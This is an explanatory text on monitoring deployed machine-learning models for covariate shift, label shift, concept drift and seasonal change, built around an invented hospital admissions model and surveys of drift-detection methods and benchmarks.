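A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the confidence scores are calibrated, their average equals the classifier's accuracy, so an operator can estimate accuracy on new cases without knowing their outcomes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this equality separately for each predicted class. The proof requires the scores to be calibrated on the cases now arriving, and scores that were calibrated on last year's data may not meet that condition.

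In the invented hospital, the model predicts a bed for every breathless patient with 60% confidence, and no bed for anyone else with 80% confidence. On an ordinary day, these confidence levels exactly match how often the predictions are correct.

| Day | Average confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 75% |
| Covariate shift | 72% | 72% |
| Label shift | 74% | 69% |
| Concept drift | 75% | 70% |

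The method correctly estimates that accuracy falls to 72% when the clinic closes and more hard cases arrive. It misses most of the fall during the influenza outbreak and all of it under home monitoring, because in both cases P(Y|X) has changed and the confidence levels are out of date. Covariate shift can also make the estimate wrong when a model's confidence levels are less exact. For example, a model may be overconfident about old patients and underconfident about young ones, and these errors may cancel out until the mix of ages changes.

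Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first correct their confidence scores using validation data with known outcomes. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence on the validation data matches accuracy. Average thresholded confidence instead estimates accuracy as the share of new cases whose confidence exceeds a cut-off. If the model is right on 90% of the validation cases, developers set the cut-off so that 90% of all validation cases exceed it.

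Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that applying a single confidence correction to all classes works badly when one class is rare. A model trained mostly on scans of healthy people tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts disease. A single correction can then make the overall average right but leave the estimate for each class wrong. Accuracy is also the wrong measure to estimate, since a model that calls everyone healthy would score close to 100%. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence, so it can also estimate sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model finds.

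Across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the error of such estimates, compared with earlier methods, by 43% for real-world classification tasks and by more than half for marking regions in images. The tests focused on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, which don't change the correct diagnosis. The results are therefore good evidence for that kind of shift, but we can learn little from them about concept drift.

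Another sign of drift can be disagreement on new data between models that fit the training data equally well. For instance, two models trained on patients under 50 may make the same predictions for all of those patients, but one may have learned that risk keeps rising with age and the other that it levels off. Their predictions then differ for 80-year-olds, so at least one model must be wrong.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a monitor called D3M, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so they train one network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each case. They sample from this range to get alternative sets of predictions.

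Before deployment, the monitor draws many small batches of cases from held-out data of the training period. For each batch, it samples several alternative models and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. After deployment, it calculates the same number for each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. This threshold gives a 10% chance of a false alarm per batch when nothing has changed. Once deployed, the monitor no longer needs the training data, which hospitals may be unable to keep or share.

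At first, the sampled predictions agreed with the main model too often to be useful, so Nguyen and colleagues also draw each predicted class at random according to its sampled probability. Some of the measured disagreement therefore reflects low confidence, which makes D3M more like the confidence methods than its description suggests. In a test on hospital records, D3M raised few alarms on data from after 2018, when the model's accuracy had hardly changed, but it did raise alarms when the researchers applied a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 to older patients.

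D3M assumes that harmful changes bring inputs on which plausible models disagree. Home monitoring brings no new inputs, so disagreement stays the same while accuracy falls. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes a similar problem with comparing separately trained models. If they all learned from the same outdated data, a change can make them all wrong in the same way, so they still agree. Training a more recent model for comparison helps, but it can take weeks or months.

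### Checking every day without crying wolf

A drift test's false-alarm rate applies to each comparison, so the chance of a false alarm grows as the test is repeated. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% rate on new data every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after a month, and the hospital can expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter test only delays the problem. With a daily rate of 0.1%, the chance is 31% after one year and 97% after ten. Operators can divide the total false-alarm rate they will accept by the number of tests they plan to run, but then they need to fix an end date, and each test becomes less sensitive.

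A drift detector can limit false alarms over repeated checks by treating its test as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that the data has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, meaning that the gambler's expected amount after the next case equals the current amount. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If the bets are fair and the gambler can't go into debt, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching c dollars to 1/c. Otherwise, gamblers who stopped on reaching c dollars would have more than $1 on average, which fair bets don't allow. A detector that raises its alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

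To apply this to data, the detector needs a quantity whose distribution is known when nothing has changed. It gives each case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If every order of the cases is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the data has.

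After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and the gambler must choose it before seeing p. Choosing −1 is a bet on strange cases: a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If every p-value is equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Now suppose the model's errors grow and the p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.6. The money typically grows by about 19% per case, and $1 becomes $100 after about 27 cases.

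The gambler needs some money left when the change comes. Someone who always chooses −1 typically loses about 4% per case before the change, because a few lucky runs account for most of the average balance. After 1,000 cases without a change, almost nothing is left. Practical detectors therefore divide the money among the three choices and keep moving some of it from one to another.

Another solution, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in effect starts a new gambler with $1 at every case and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches c. It reacts faster but gives a weaker guarantee. If nothing changes, a false alarm will still come eventually, but the first takes at least c cases on average.

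### Separating harmless from harmful change

An ordinary conformal martingale detects any departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts to covariate shift and raises an alarm only when the adjustment fails. The system runs two martingales side by side. The main one uses scores based on the model's errors, so it needs outcomes. The other needs only the inputs, and it scores each case by its distance from the most similar earlier cases.

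At first, both give every earlier case equal weight when comparing new cases with earlier ones. When the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH begins to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. It uses a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, as in the tests above, but calculates weights from the classifier's output. When the lung clinic closes, each earlier breathless patient should count 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 times, and every other earlier patient 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 times.

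The main martingale then uses weighted p-values, which count each earlier case according to its weight. A new set of patients may produce larger errors simply because more of them are hard to predict. The weights make hard cases count for as much among the earlier cases as they do among the new ones, so those errors no longer look unusual. If P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bets are fair. WATCH also uses the weights to adjust the width of the model's prediction intervals.

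Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age:

- More young adults arrive. The input martingale rises, but the training data included many young adults, so the weights correct for the change and the main martingale raises no alarm.
- Patients arrive who are much older than those in the training data. Both martingales rise, because no weighting can make up for missing cases. WATCH diagnoses an extreme covariate shift.
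- A new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children. The ages stay the same, so only the main martingale rises, and WATCH diagnoses concept drift.

The diagnosis is less reliable when inputs and outcomes change together. In the influenza outbreak, the share of breathless patients rises and so does each patient's chance of admission. If both martingales detect this, WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift, even though the hospital has seen many patients of both kinds before. Poorly estimated weights can also set off the main martingale, because the limit on false alarms assumes that the weights are correct.

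The guarantee also requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases came before it. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from early versions of their paper and later added it. They show that the covariate shift they test for meets the condition, so their experiments are still valid.

In tests on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconducting materials, WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 cases. An earlier betting method, which tracks how often outcomes fall outside the model's prediction intervals, took 537 to 803. Ordinary conformal martingales, which lack WATCH's weights, were as fast as WATCH, so the weights help by preventing unnecessary alarms.

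Oda proposes a different way to separate the causes, which compares the data directly and doesn't involve the deployed model. It trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new. One sees only the inputs, and the other also sees the outcomes. If Z records whether a case is old or new, the information that the data contains about Z splits into two parts:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

The first part measures the change in inputs. The second measures how much the outcomes help once the inputs are known, and it is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed. During the influenza outbreak, both parts are above zero, and with enough data Oda's monitor would report concept drift. If old and new inputs hardly overlap, the monitor labels the two periods "incomparable" because there are too few similar cases to show whether P(Y|X) has changed.

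This method is slow because it needs a full window of recent outcomes. In Oda's tests it took 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH took 34 to 51 cases when the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed abruptly, but it was much slower when the change was slight.

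## How far can a drift alarm be trusted?

A drift alarm can go off when nothing has changed, or when the data has changed but the model still works. It can also miss harmful changes. Researchers have measured these errors mostly on data with changes they created, because they rarely know exactly when real data changed.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset of American census records with 14 variables. Each day's batch was a random sample of the same data as the reference, so any alarm was false. In a second test, with batches of 200 records, Singh shifted people's ages upwards over ten days and counted the days on which each detector raised an alarm. The table gives averages over five repetitions. LSDD, a relative of MMD, estimates the difference between two distributions directly.

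| Detector | False-alarm days in 30 (50 records a day) | 100 records | 200 records | Drift days detected (5-year shift) | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI's false alarms come largely from sampling noise. When a bin's recent share a is close to its reference share e, its term in the PSI formula is roughly (a − e)²/e. In a batch of n records, the variance of a due to chance is e(1 − e)/n, so the term averages (1 − e)/n. Adding these averages over ten bins gives the average PSI of 9/n from the previous section, or 0.18 for 50 records. With daily batches of that size, a single variable would exceed the usual threshold of 0.2 on about 35% of days, and at least one of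 14 independent variables would exceed it almost every day.

With 100 records, though, the same calculation predicts about 7 false alarms in 30 days, and Singh counted 29. The count may have been higher because variables with many categories, such as country of birth, ended up with more than ten bins.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms. But for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, LSDD and MMD, the paper's tables list identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size from 50 to 500. A test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but LSDD and MMD averaged about 0.3 with or without the correction. That is close to the 0.2 expected at the corrected level of 0.7%, so both sets of figures may come from the stricter test. The corrected level is also doubtful,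 because dividing 5% by the 14 variables gives 0.36%.

A low false-alarm rate is no use if the detector also misses real changes, as MMD did here. Even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose one day in 100 has a change as large as the 20-year shift. At Singh's rates for 200 records, PSI would raise about 61 alarms in 1,000 days, of which about 8 would be correct. Kolmogorov–Smirnov would raise about 16, of which 9 would be correct.

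Operators can make PSI more reliable by matching the threshold to the batch size. For one ten-bin variable, a threshold of about 0.34 for batches of 50 records, or 0.085 for batches of 200, limits false alarms to 5% of days. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes a replacement for PSI in banking whose thresholds depend on both the sample size and the number of categories. The new statistic can also allow for a tolerable amount of change, so that a bank with very large samples doesn't get alarms about trivial differences.

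### Alarms for harmless changes

Oda compared detectors on four kinds of artificial stream, with ten random versions of each. Every stream had 20,000 cases, and any change came at case 10,000. Two kinds contained concept drift. In SEA streams, the threshold between the two classes moved, and in STAGGER streams, a new logical rule replaced the old one. The third kind had only covariate shift, and the fourth never changed.

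Among the detectors that track errors, DDM raised false alarms in 65% of runs, ADWIN in 18% and Page–Hinkley in 13%. ADWIN also missed 60% of the SEA changes. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on unchanged streams, but found none for DDM. At such a setting, Page–Hinkley missed every SEA change. ADWIN and Page–Hinkley still raised alarms on the covariate shift. D3, a classifier that tries to tell old data from new, raised no false alarms but missed every concept change.

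*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) deals with false alarms caused by label shift by tracking recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly rules out. At the invented hospital, a model that predicts a bed for every breathless patient has a recall of 50% and a specificity of 86%. Both stay the same during the influenza outbreak, when accuracy falls, but drop to 40% and 80% under home monitoring. In tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, a detector based on these two measures raised no extra false alarms under label shift.

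Recall and specificity still respond to covariate shift. When the lung clinic closes, recall rises to 67% and specificity falls to 75%, because breathless patients now make up more of both groups. An alarm from this detector therefore doesn't prove that P(Y|X) has changed.

Oda's own monitor is designed to separate the two causes. It measures how well the inputs distinguish old cases from new ones, and how much the outcomes improve that distinction once the inputs are known. The table gives the exact values for the invented hospital, assuming equal numbers of old and new cases. Their sum cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

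| Change | Information in inputs | Added by outcomes | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clinic closes | 0.013 | 0 | Only P(X) changed |
| Influenza outbreak | 0.002 | 0.012 | P(Y\|X) changed |
| Home monitoring begins | 0 | 0.005 | P(Y\|X) changed |

The diagnoses are right, but the values are small because admissions are hard to predict even when nothing changes. Even with perfect classifiers, a hospital with 200 arrivals a day would need about nine days of outcomes for the home-monitoring value to reach three times its standard error.

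The monitor has a third verdict, "incomparable", because of the ln 2 limit. Suppose the hospital stops treating adults and becomes a children's hospital. Age alone would then distinguish old cases from new almost perfectly. Outcomes could add almost nothing, so the second value would be near zero whether or not the admission rules had changed. When the inputs alone account for more than 90% of the maximum, the monitor therefore returns "incomparable" instead of a diagnosis, with a recommendation to collect data or choose a new reference window. Oda's benchmark didn't test this verdict, because its covariate shifts were too mild to reach the cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 80% or 95% therefore changed none of the results.

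Weak classifiers can also mislead the monitor. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proves that the second value can be too high only if the classifier of inputs is poor, and too low only if the classifier of inputs and outcomes together is poor. If the input classifier misses a change in the inputs that the other classifier detects, the gap between them looks like concept drift. When Oda added up to 510 irrelevant variables to data with two useful ones, the estimates shrank toward zero, so a monitor with many irrelevant variables is more likely to miss concept drift than to report it falsely.

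A simpler check is to train one model on each period and test each on the other's data. Oda shows that this can make covariate shift look like concept drift, because each model is then tested on inputs outside its training range. For two artificial datasets with identical rules, the apparent difference between the rules rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the datasets' inputs moved apart.

The diagnosis is useful only if it changes what operators do. Oda compared several policies for responding to the monitor's alarms, including these three:

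| Policy | Accuracy after SEA change | After STAGGER change | After covariate shift | Labels spent on covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Always retrain | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Retrain only for concept drift | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

Always retraining used 2,000 labels on the covariate shift and raised accuracy by 0.002. The diagnosis avoided the need for those labels but didn't improve accuracy, so its value depends on how much labels cost and how often harmless changes occur. The test also favours leaving the model alone, because the old model already handled the new inputs about as well as a retrained one. If the shift had brought in patients the model handled badly, retraining could have helped even though P(Y|X) was the same.

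Oda's monitor had no false alarms, missed changes or wrong diagnoses in the benchmark. But Oda designed both the method and the test, and most of the streams were artificial. Even with no false alarms in 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The main real-data test used INSECTS, a dataset with five documented changes linked to temperature. The monitor detected them, but so did every other method that compared how inputs relate to outcomes.

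Borderline changes are harder to diagnose. When Oda repeatedly checked changes close to the monitor's threshold, it gave a verdict in 63% of runs, and those verdicts split almost evenly between the two possible actions. A version based on betting, like the martingales in the previous section, usually gave no verdict in such cases, but it took about twice as long to detect clear changes.

### When outcomes are late or missing

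*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors and variants on seven artificial streams. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four changes, 20,000 cases apart. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, the detectors DDM and ADWIN found all four changes in a stream called MIXED, but took just over 10,000 cases to find each one, so the outdated model stayed in use for about half the time until the next change.

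Oda's concept drift alarms were also delayed by the full time it took labels to arrive, but the covariate shift alarms were not, because they don't need outcomes.

In an example Alencar and colleagues ran with the drift detector ADWIN, late labels reduced a model's accuracy from 81% to 66%. The late alarms don't explain all of this loss, because the replacement models also had to learn from late labels.

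Some detectors raised a great many alarms when labels arrived late. The Wilcoxon test, which here compared windows of ten results at the 5% significance level, found all four changes in every stream. But it also raised about 1,560 to 2,580 alarms per stream, so some were bound to fall close to a real change.

The researchers also withheld 99% of the labels. In three of the seven streams, DDM then typically found none of the four changes. In the MIXED stream it found all four, but Alencar and colleagues report a median of 378 alarms and conclude that its false-alarm rate was high. These can't all be separate alarms, because the stream had only about 1,000 labels and DDM was set to need at least 30 before each alarm, which allows at most 33. The software probably kept reporting each alarm until the next label arrived, about 100 cases later, so four alarms would have been counted as roughly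 400. So the evidence that missing labels cause missed changes is stronger than the evidence that they cause hundreds of false alarms.

To estimate performance while labels are pending, Prati and de Faria propose counting each unlabeled case using the model's own class probabilities. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of admission, the patient counts as 0.7 of an admission until the outcome arrives. This corrected recall in some real datasets, but only partly corrected precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and specificity. Like the confidence-based estimates in the previous section, the method depends on the model staying calibrated.

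### Scoring the alarms

Detector rankings depend on how researchers count alarms. In older studies, researchers often retrained a model after each alarm and credited the detector with the model's accuracy. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues object that this confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). Simply retraining the model every 1,000 cases might score well without detecting any drift.

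Cerqueira and colleagues instead insert changes at known points and count an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set number of cases after a change. Any other alarm counts as false. They can't sensibly count correct silences, because a stream has countless moments at which no change occurs. Repeated alarms for the same change can inflate ordinary recall. If a detector finds three of four changes and raises three alarms for each, ordinary recall counts nine successes and one failure, or 90%. The researchers' "episode recall" counts each change once and gives 75%.

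Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, sort alarms in a similar way. The first alarm in a window is a true detection, later ones in the same window are repeats, and the rest are false. Repeats count neither for nor against the detector. The overall score is

M = D × (1 − F) × (1 − T)

where D is the share of changes detected, F is the share of false alarms among all alarms except repeats, and T is the average delay as a share of the window. Take a stream of 100,000 cases with four changes and windows of 1,000 cases. The clock that goes off every 1,000 cases would detect all four, so D is 1. But 96 of its 100 alarms would be false, and the average delay would be about half a window. Its score is 1 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02.

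A detector's score also depends on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. By an older combined score, DDM was the best of three detectors with the first model and the worst with the second. This may help explain why DDM had relatively few false alarms in their main benchmark but many in Oda's, which used yet another model.

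Their main benchmark covered ten detectors and 16 datasets, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. All the detectors ran with default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Cerqueira and colleagues found that settings tuned on other datasets worked significantly better than the defaults. They built their test streams by shuffling the records of seven real datasets, then inserting changes. Shuffling removes unknown changes but also removes seasons, so their scores don't measure how often a detector would flag a seasonal change as drift.

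### Changes that detectors miss

Many detectors compare two windows of data. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out which changes such detectors would miss even with unlimited data. A detector that compares each seven-day window with the one before can't detect an established weekly pattern, because both windows contain one full cycle. A better measure of difference doesn't help, because the data in the two windows has the same overall distribution.

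The researchers confirmed this with artificial streams that alternated between two states in step with the detector's 100-case windows. In 90% of 500 runs, the lowest p-value in the stream was above 0.27, far too high to trigger an alarm. With a fixed reference window of 150 cases, which didn't match the cycle, the detector found the change in nearly every run. A fixed window can still miss other patterns, such as a later cycle that matches the length of the recent window and has the same average as the reference period.

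A more ordinary problem is that alarms can miss slow change. The mean age of the Perth hospital's patients, for example, rose by an average of about two days per week. No practical test would detect this by comparing one week with the next, but a comparison with the first year eventually would. Hinder and colleagues show that combining detectors with different windows helps, because a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

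Operators can also use these gaps by choosing windows that hide a cycle they expect. Hinder and colleagues tried this on pressure data from a water network, where a leak shows up as drift but demand also varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. The detector flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly flagged the leak when they were one week long.

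## How should a system treat changes that come back every year?

Suppose a hospital admitted an average of 140 patients a day last winter and 100 a day last summer. This January, the average is 160, up 60% from last summer and 14% from last winter.

A hospital may see 20 more patients a day in January than in summer. A drift detector that uses summer as its reference window would raise an alarm every winter, and staff would learn to ignore it. But attributing the whole rise to winter would also be a mistake. Some of the extra patients may be coming because a nearby hospital has closed, and they will still be coming in July.

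Earlier figures can help separate the two explanations. If the hospital admitted 88 patients a day in the summer before last, admissions in both seasons have grown by 14% in a year, so the growth has little to do with winter. If it admitted 100 a day in both summers, the increase is new this winter, and the most likely causes are a harsher season or something that changed in the autumn.

The size of the unexplained rise also depends on how winter affects admissions. If winter multiplies them by 1.4, today's 160 corresponds to 114 on a summer day. If winter adds 40 patients, today's 160 corresponds to 120. A single past winter fits both assumptions equally well.

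### Why one or two past winters are a weak baseline

To know whether 160 is unusual for a winter, the hospital has to know how much winters differ from one another. One past winter gives no information about that, and two give very little. If winter averages follow a normal distribution without a trend, the next one should fall, 95% of the time, within

x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past winters, x̄ and s are their mean and standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. With two past winters of 130 and 140, t is 12.7 and the range runs from 25 to 245 admissions a day, which excludes almost nothing. With five winters of the same mean and spread, t falls to 2.8 and the range is about 113 to 157, so 160 would stand out. The hundreds of daily figures within each winter don't help much, because in a bad influenza year most days are bad together.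 Older winters narrow the range, but they also describe a hospital with different patients and different rules.

Influenza seasons vary widely in timing as well as severity. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, dated the start and peak of each American season from 2003 to 2013. Excluding the 2009 pandemic, the start ranged from the last week of October to late February, and the peak from Christmas week to the middle of March. The 2011–12 season came latest, and the next one began in November. A hospital with only the 2011–12 season as its baseline would have had an alarm in December 2012, although influenza had just come early.

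Olson and colleagues measured each season against a Serfling baseline, a standard tool in influenza surveillance. The baseline is a smooth yearly wave fitted to the weeks without an epidemic, so every epidemic rises above it. This helps a health department tell when influenza has arrived, but a hospital that wants to know whether this winter is unlike other winters needs a baseline that includes past epidemics.

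### Building the season into the model and the alarm

Seasonal patterns can appear in data that doesn't seem seasonal. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for finding changes in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. The dispatchers' free-text notes alone separated warm months from cold ones. For models that get worse at the same time every year, they suggest calendar features, seasonal recalibration and alarm thresholds, or a separate model for each season.

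Calendar features work like the season input in the first section's influenza example. Developers often use sine and cosine to encode the day of the year as a point on a circle, so that 31 December lies next to 1 January. With only one year of records, however, the model can't distinguish a seasonal pattern from a one-off event. If a bus crash filled the wards last 3 March, the model may predict full wards every 3 March.

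A drift detector can use a season-matched reference window, which compares this January with earlier Januaries. This removes the yearly false alarm, but each comparison also includes at least a year of gradual change. If the reference year was abnormal, normal data can also look like drift, as when an ordinary winter is compared with a pandemic winter.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) describes a similar problem in weather records from Wabush, in eastern Canada. Heavy rain is frequent there every summer, but methods that define "normal" as whatever is common over the whole year flag it as an anomaly. The paper's system, AnDri, keeps a list of normal patterns and switches each one on or off according to how often it has occurred recently.

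Alarm thresholds can also change with the season. If daily admissions vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about the square root of their average, or 10 in summer and 12 in winter. A threshold three standard deviations above the average is then 130 in summer and about 175 in winter. Using 130 all year would set off an alarm on most winter days, and using 175 would miss a summer surge of 70%. Real admissions vary by more than chance, so the thresholds would have to be higher.

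Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities. In the first section's influenza example, a model that ignored the season gave breathless patients a 69% chance of admission and other patients 27%. As odds (the chance of admission divided by the chance of going home), these are 2.25 and 0.375. Multiplying both by 4/3 in winter gives 75% and 33%, and multiplying both by 2/3 in summer gives 60% and 20%, which are the true rates. One number per season is enough here because winter brings only a label shift. If winter also changed which symptoms matter, the hospital would need a separate winter model, and each model would learn from only part of the year's data.

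### Holidays and seasons that move

Easter Sunday fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026. A detector that compares the first week of April 2026 with the same week in 2025 is comparing a holiday weekend with ordinary days. Two weeks later, the holiday weekend is in the 2025 data instead. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year, and China's Spring Festival moves between late January and late February.

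Developers can handle holidays whose dates move, such as Easter, by giving the model the number of days until or since the holiday and by using the same count to match reference windows. Christmas keeps its date but changes its weekday, so the model may need both the date and the weekday. Data is still scarce, because five years of records contain only five Easters.

Influenza arrives at a different time each year, so a hospital can't look up the date in advance. Suppose the hospital admits 100 patients a day without influenza and 140 with it, and that influenza arrived in late February last year but in late November this year. Admissions this December would be 40 a day higher than last December, even though the season is no worse. The hospital could instead compare weeks counted from the start of each season, but the start is clear only after a few weeks. It could also compare December with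 all the weeks from November to March in earlier years. An average of 140 a day would then look normal, but so would a rise to 140 that had nothing to do with influenza.

Measuring a seasonal change directly often works better than relying on the calendar. A model that receives the share of recent laboratory tests that were positive for influenza can respond to an early flu season, even if no season in its training data started in November.

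### Why a model trained on recent data forgets winter

Many systems adapt by training only on the latest data. A model trained on the previous 90 days is always about one season behind. On 1 December its training data covers September, October and November, and it doesn't cover the whole winter until 1 March, when winter is ending. A full-year window avoids this lag but contains only one winter, with the weaknesses described above.

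In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting in a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts outcomes for new rows of a table from example rows with known outcomes. Operators adapt it by changing the examples, without retraining. The researchers gave it the latest 1,000 rows and dropped the oldest as new ones arrived (first in, first out). In a hospital with 200 arrivals a day, 1,000 rows would cover five days.

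In three kinds of artificial data stream, an earlier rule returned. Over the next 500 rows, the first-in-first-out model was right only 17% to 51% of the time because its examples still came from the rule that had just ended. When it had past rows from the returning rule, it was right at least 99% of the time.

This result does not show that every system should store its past. Wu and colleagues also tried a reset, which empties the memory when the detector DDM raises an alarm and refills it with new rows. With the reset, accuracy over the same 500 rows was 81% to 88%. The model soon caught up because the rules in these streams take only about 200 rows to learn.

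Memory is worth more when a rule takes longer to learn. Let a(n) be the model's accuracy after it has learned from n new rows, and let a* be its accuracy with stored rows. If a season lasts J batches of B rows, the average gain from using the stored rows is roughly

(1/J) Σ max(0, a* − a(jB)), for j from 1 to J − 1

Suppose a model that uses stored rows is 90% accurate, while one that starts again reaches 70% after one batch, 80% after two, 86% after three and 90% after four. The gaps add up to 34 percentage points, leaving out the first batch, when neither model can respond to the new season because no outcomes from it have arrived. Stored rows therefore raise average accuracy by 3.4 points over a season of 10 batches, but by less than one point over a season of 40. If one batch is enough to relearn the rule, the gain is zero.

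Wu and colleagues built MICE, a system that stores past examples and combines predictions based on them with predictions based on recent rows. It gives most weight to whichever examples worked best on the last batch with known outcomes. A second step limits the damage when stored examples lead to wrong predictions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test streams | Latest 1,000 rows | Reset after alarm | MICE |
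|---|---|---|---|
| 24 artificial, including rules that are slow to learn | 61.9% | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| 30 artificial, with rules that are quick to learn | 87.6% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 29 real | 83.3% | 81.5% | 83.8% |

On the real streams, resetting was worse than doing nothing special, and stored examples added only half a point overall. Their largest gain, 4.7 points, was on a stream with a daily cycle. A plain memory of 3,000 rows beat a version of MICE on 21 of the 29 real streams and needed about 2.5 times less computation. That version of MICE was still slightly ahead on average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

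Each block of stored examples also has to come from a single state. When Wu and colleagues shifted the changes so that the stored blocks mixed two rules, using stored examples went from 3.1 points better than resetting to 3.7 points worse. A hospital that stores "January to April" as winter may therefore do worse than one that stores nothing, because that block could mix winter and spring patterns.

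These results suggest keeping a stored winter model when winters resemble each other and are short compared with the time needed to relearn them. A model of ordinary admissions with 200 new cases a day may recover within days. A model of a rare complication with two cases a week would collect about 25 in a whole winter, so what it learned last winter is valuable. A stored model also helps when labels arrive late. If a hospital reset its 30-day readmission model on 1 December, the model would have no complete winter outcomes until January.

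### Recognising a season that has returned

A system with several stored models has to decide which one to use. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of forecasters for series such as electricity use. The pool identifies each state of the series by the mean and standard deviation of recent values, and uses the forecaster whose stored figures are closest to the current ones. If the current mean is more than three standard deviations from the closest match, the pool copies that forecaster and trains the copy on the new state. Only the chosen forecaster learns from new data, so summer data can't overwrite what the winter forecaster has learned.

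Zhan and colleagues added the pool to seven types of forecasting model and tested each on eight datasets. It reduced the squared error in 47 of the 56 combinations, by 3.5% on average and by 24% at best. It made no difference on road traffic data.

However, the study gives little evidence about yearly seasons. The 24% reduction was for exchange rates, which have no obvious season. The next largest, 18%, was for electrical equipment data covering only 150 days. Four years of hourly dew point readings have a clear yearly cycle, but the change in error there ranged from a 0.4% reduction to a 1.4% increase. Each forecast covered at most the next 60 hours and used the previous 60, which probably gave the model enough information about the season.

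The pool's default settings also don't suit an annual cycle. The pool deletes a forecaster whose idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of predictions it has made. If a winter forecaster makes one prediction a day for 90 days, the pool deletes it after 135 idle days, in the middle of July. For yearly seasons, operators would have to move deleted forecasters to disk, an option Zhan and colleagues mention.

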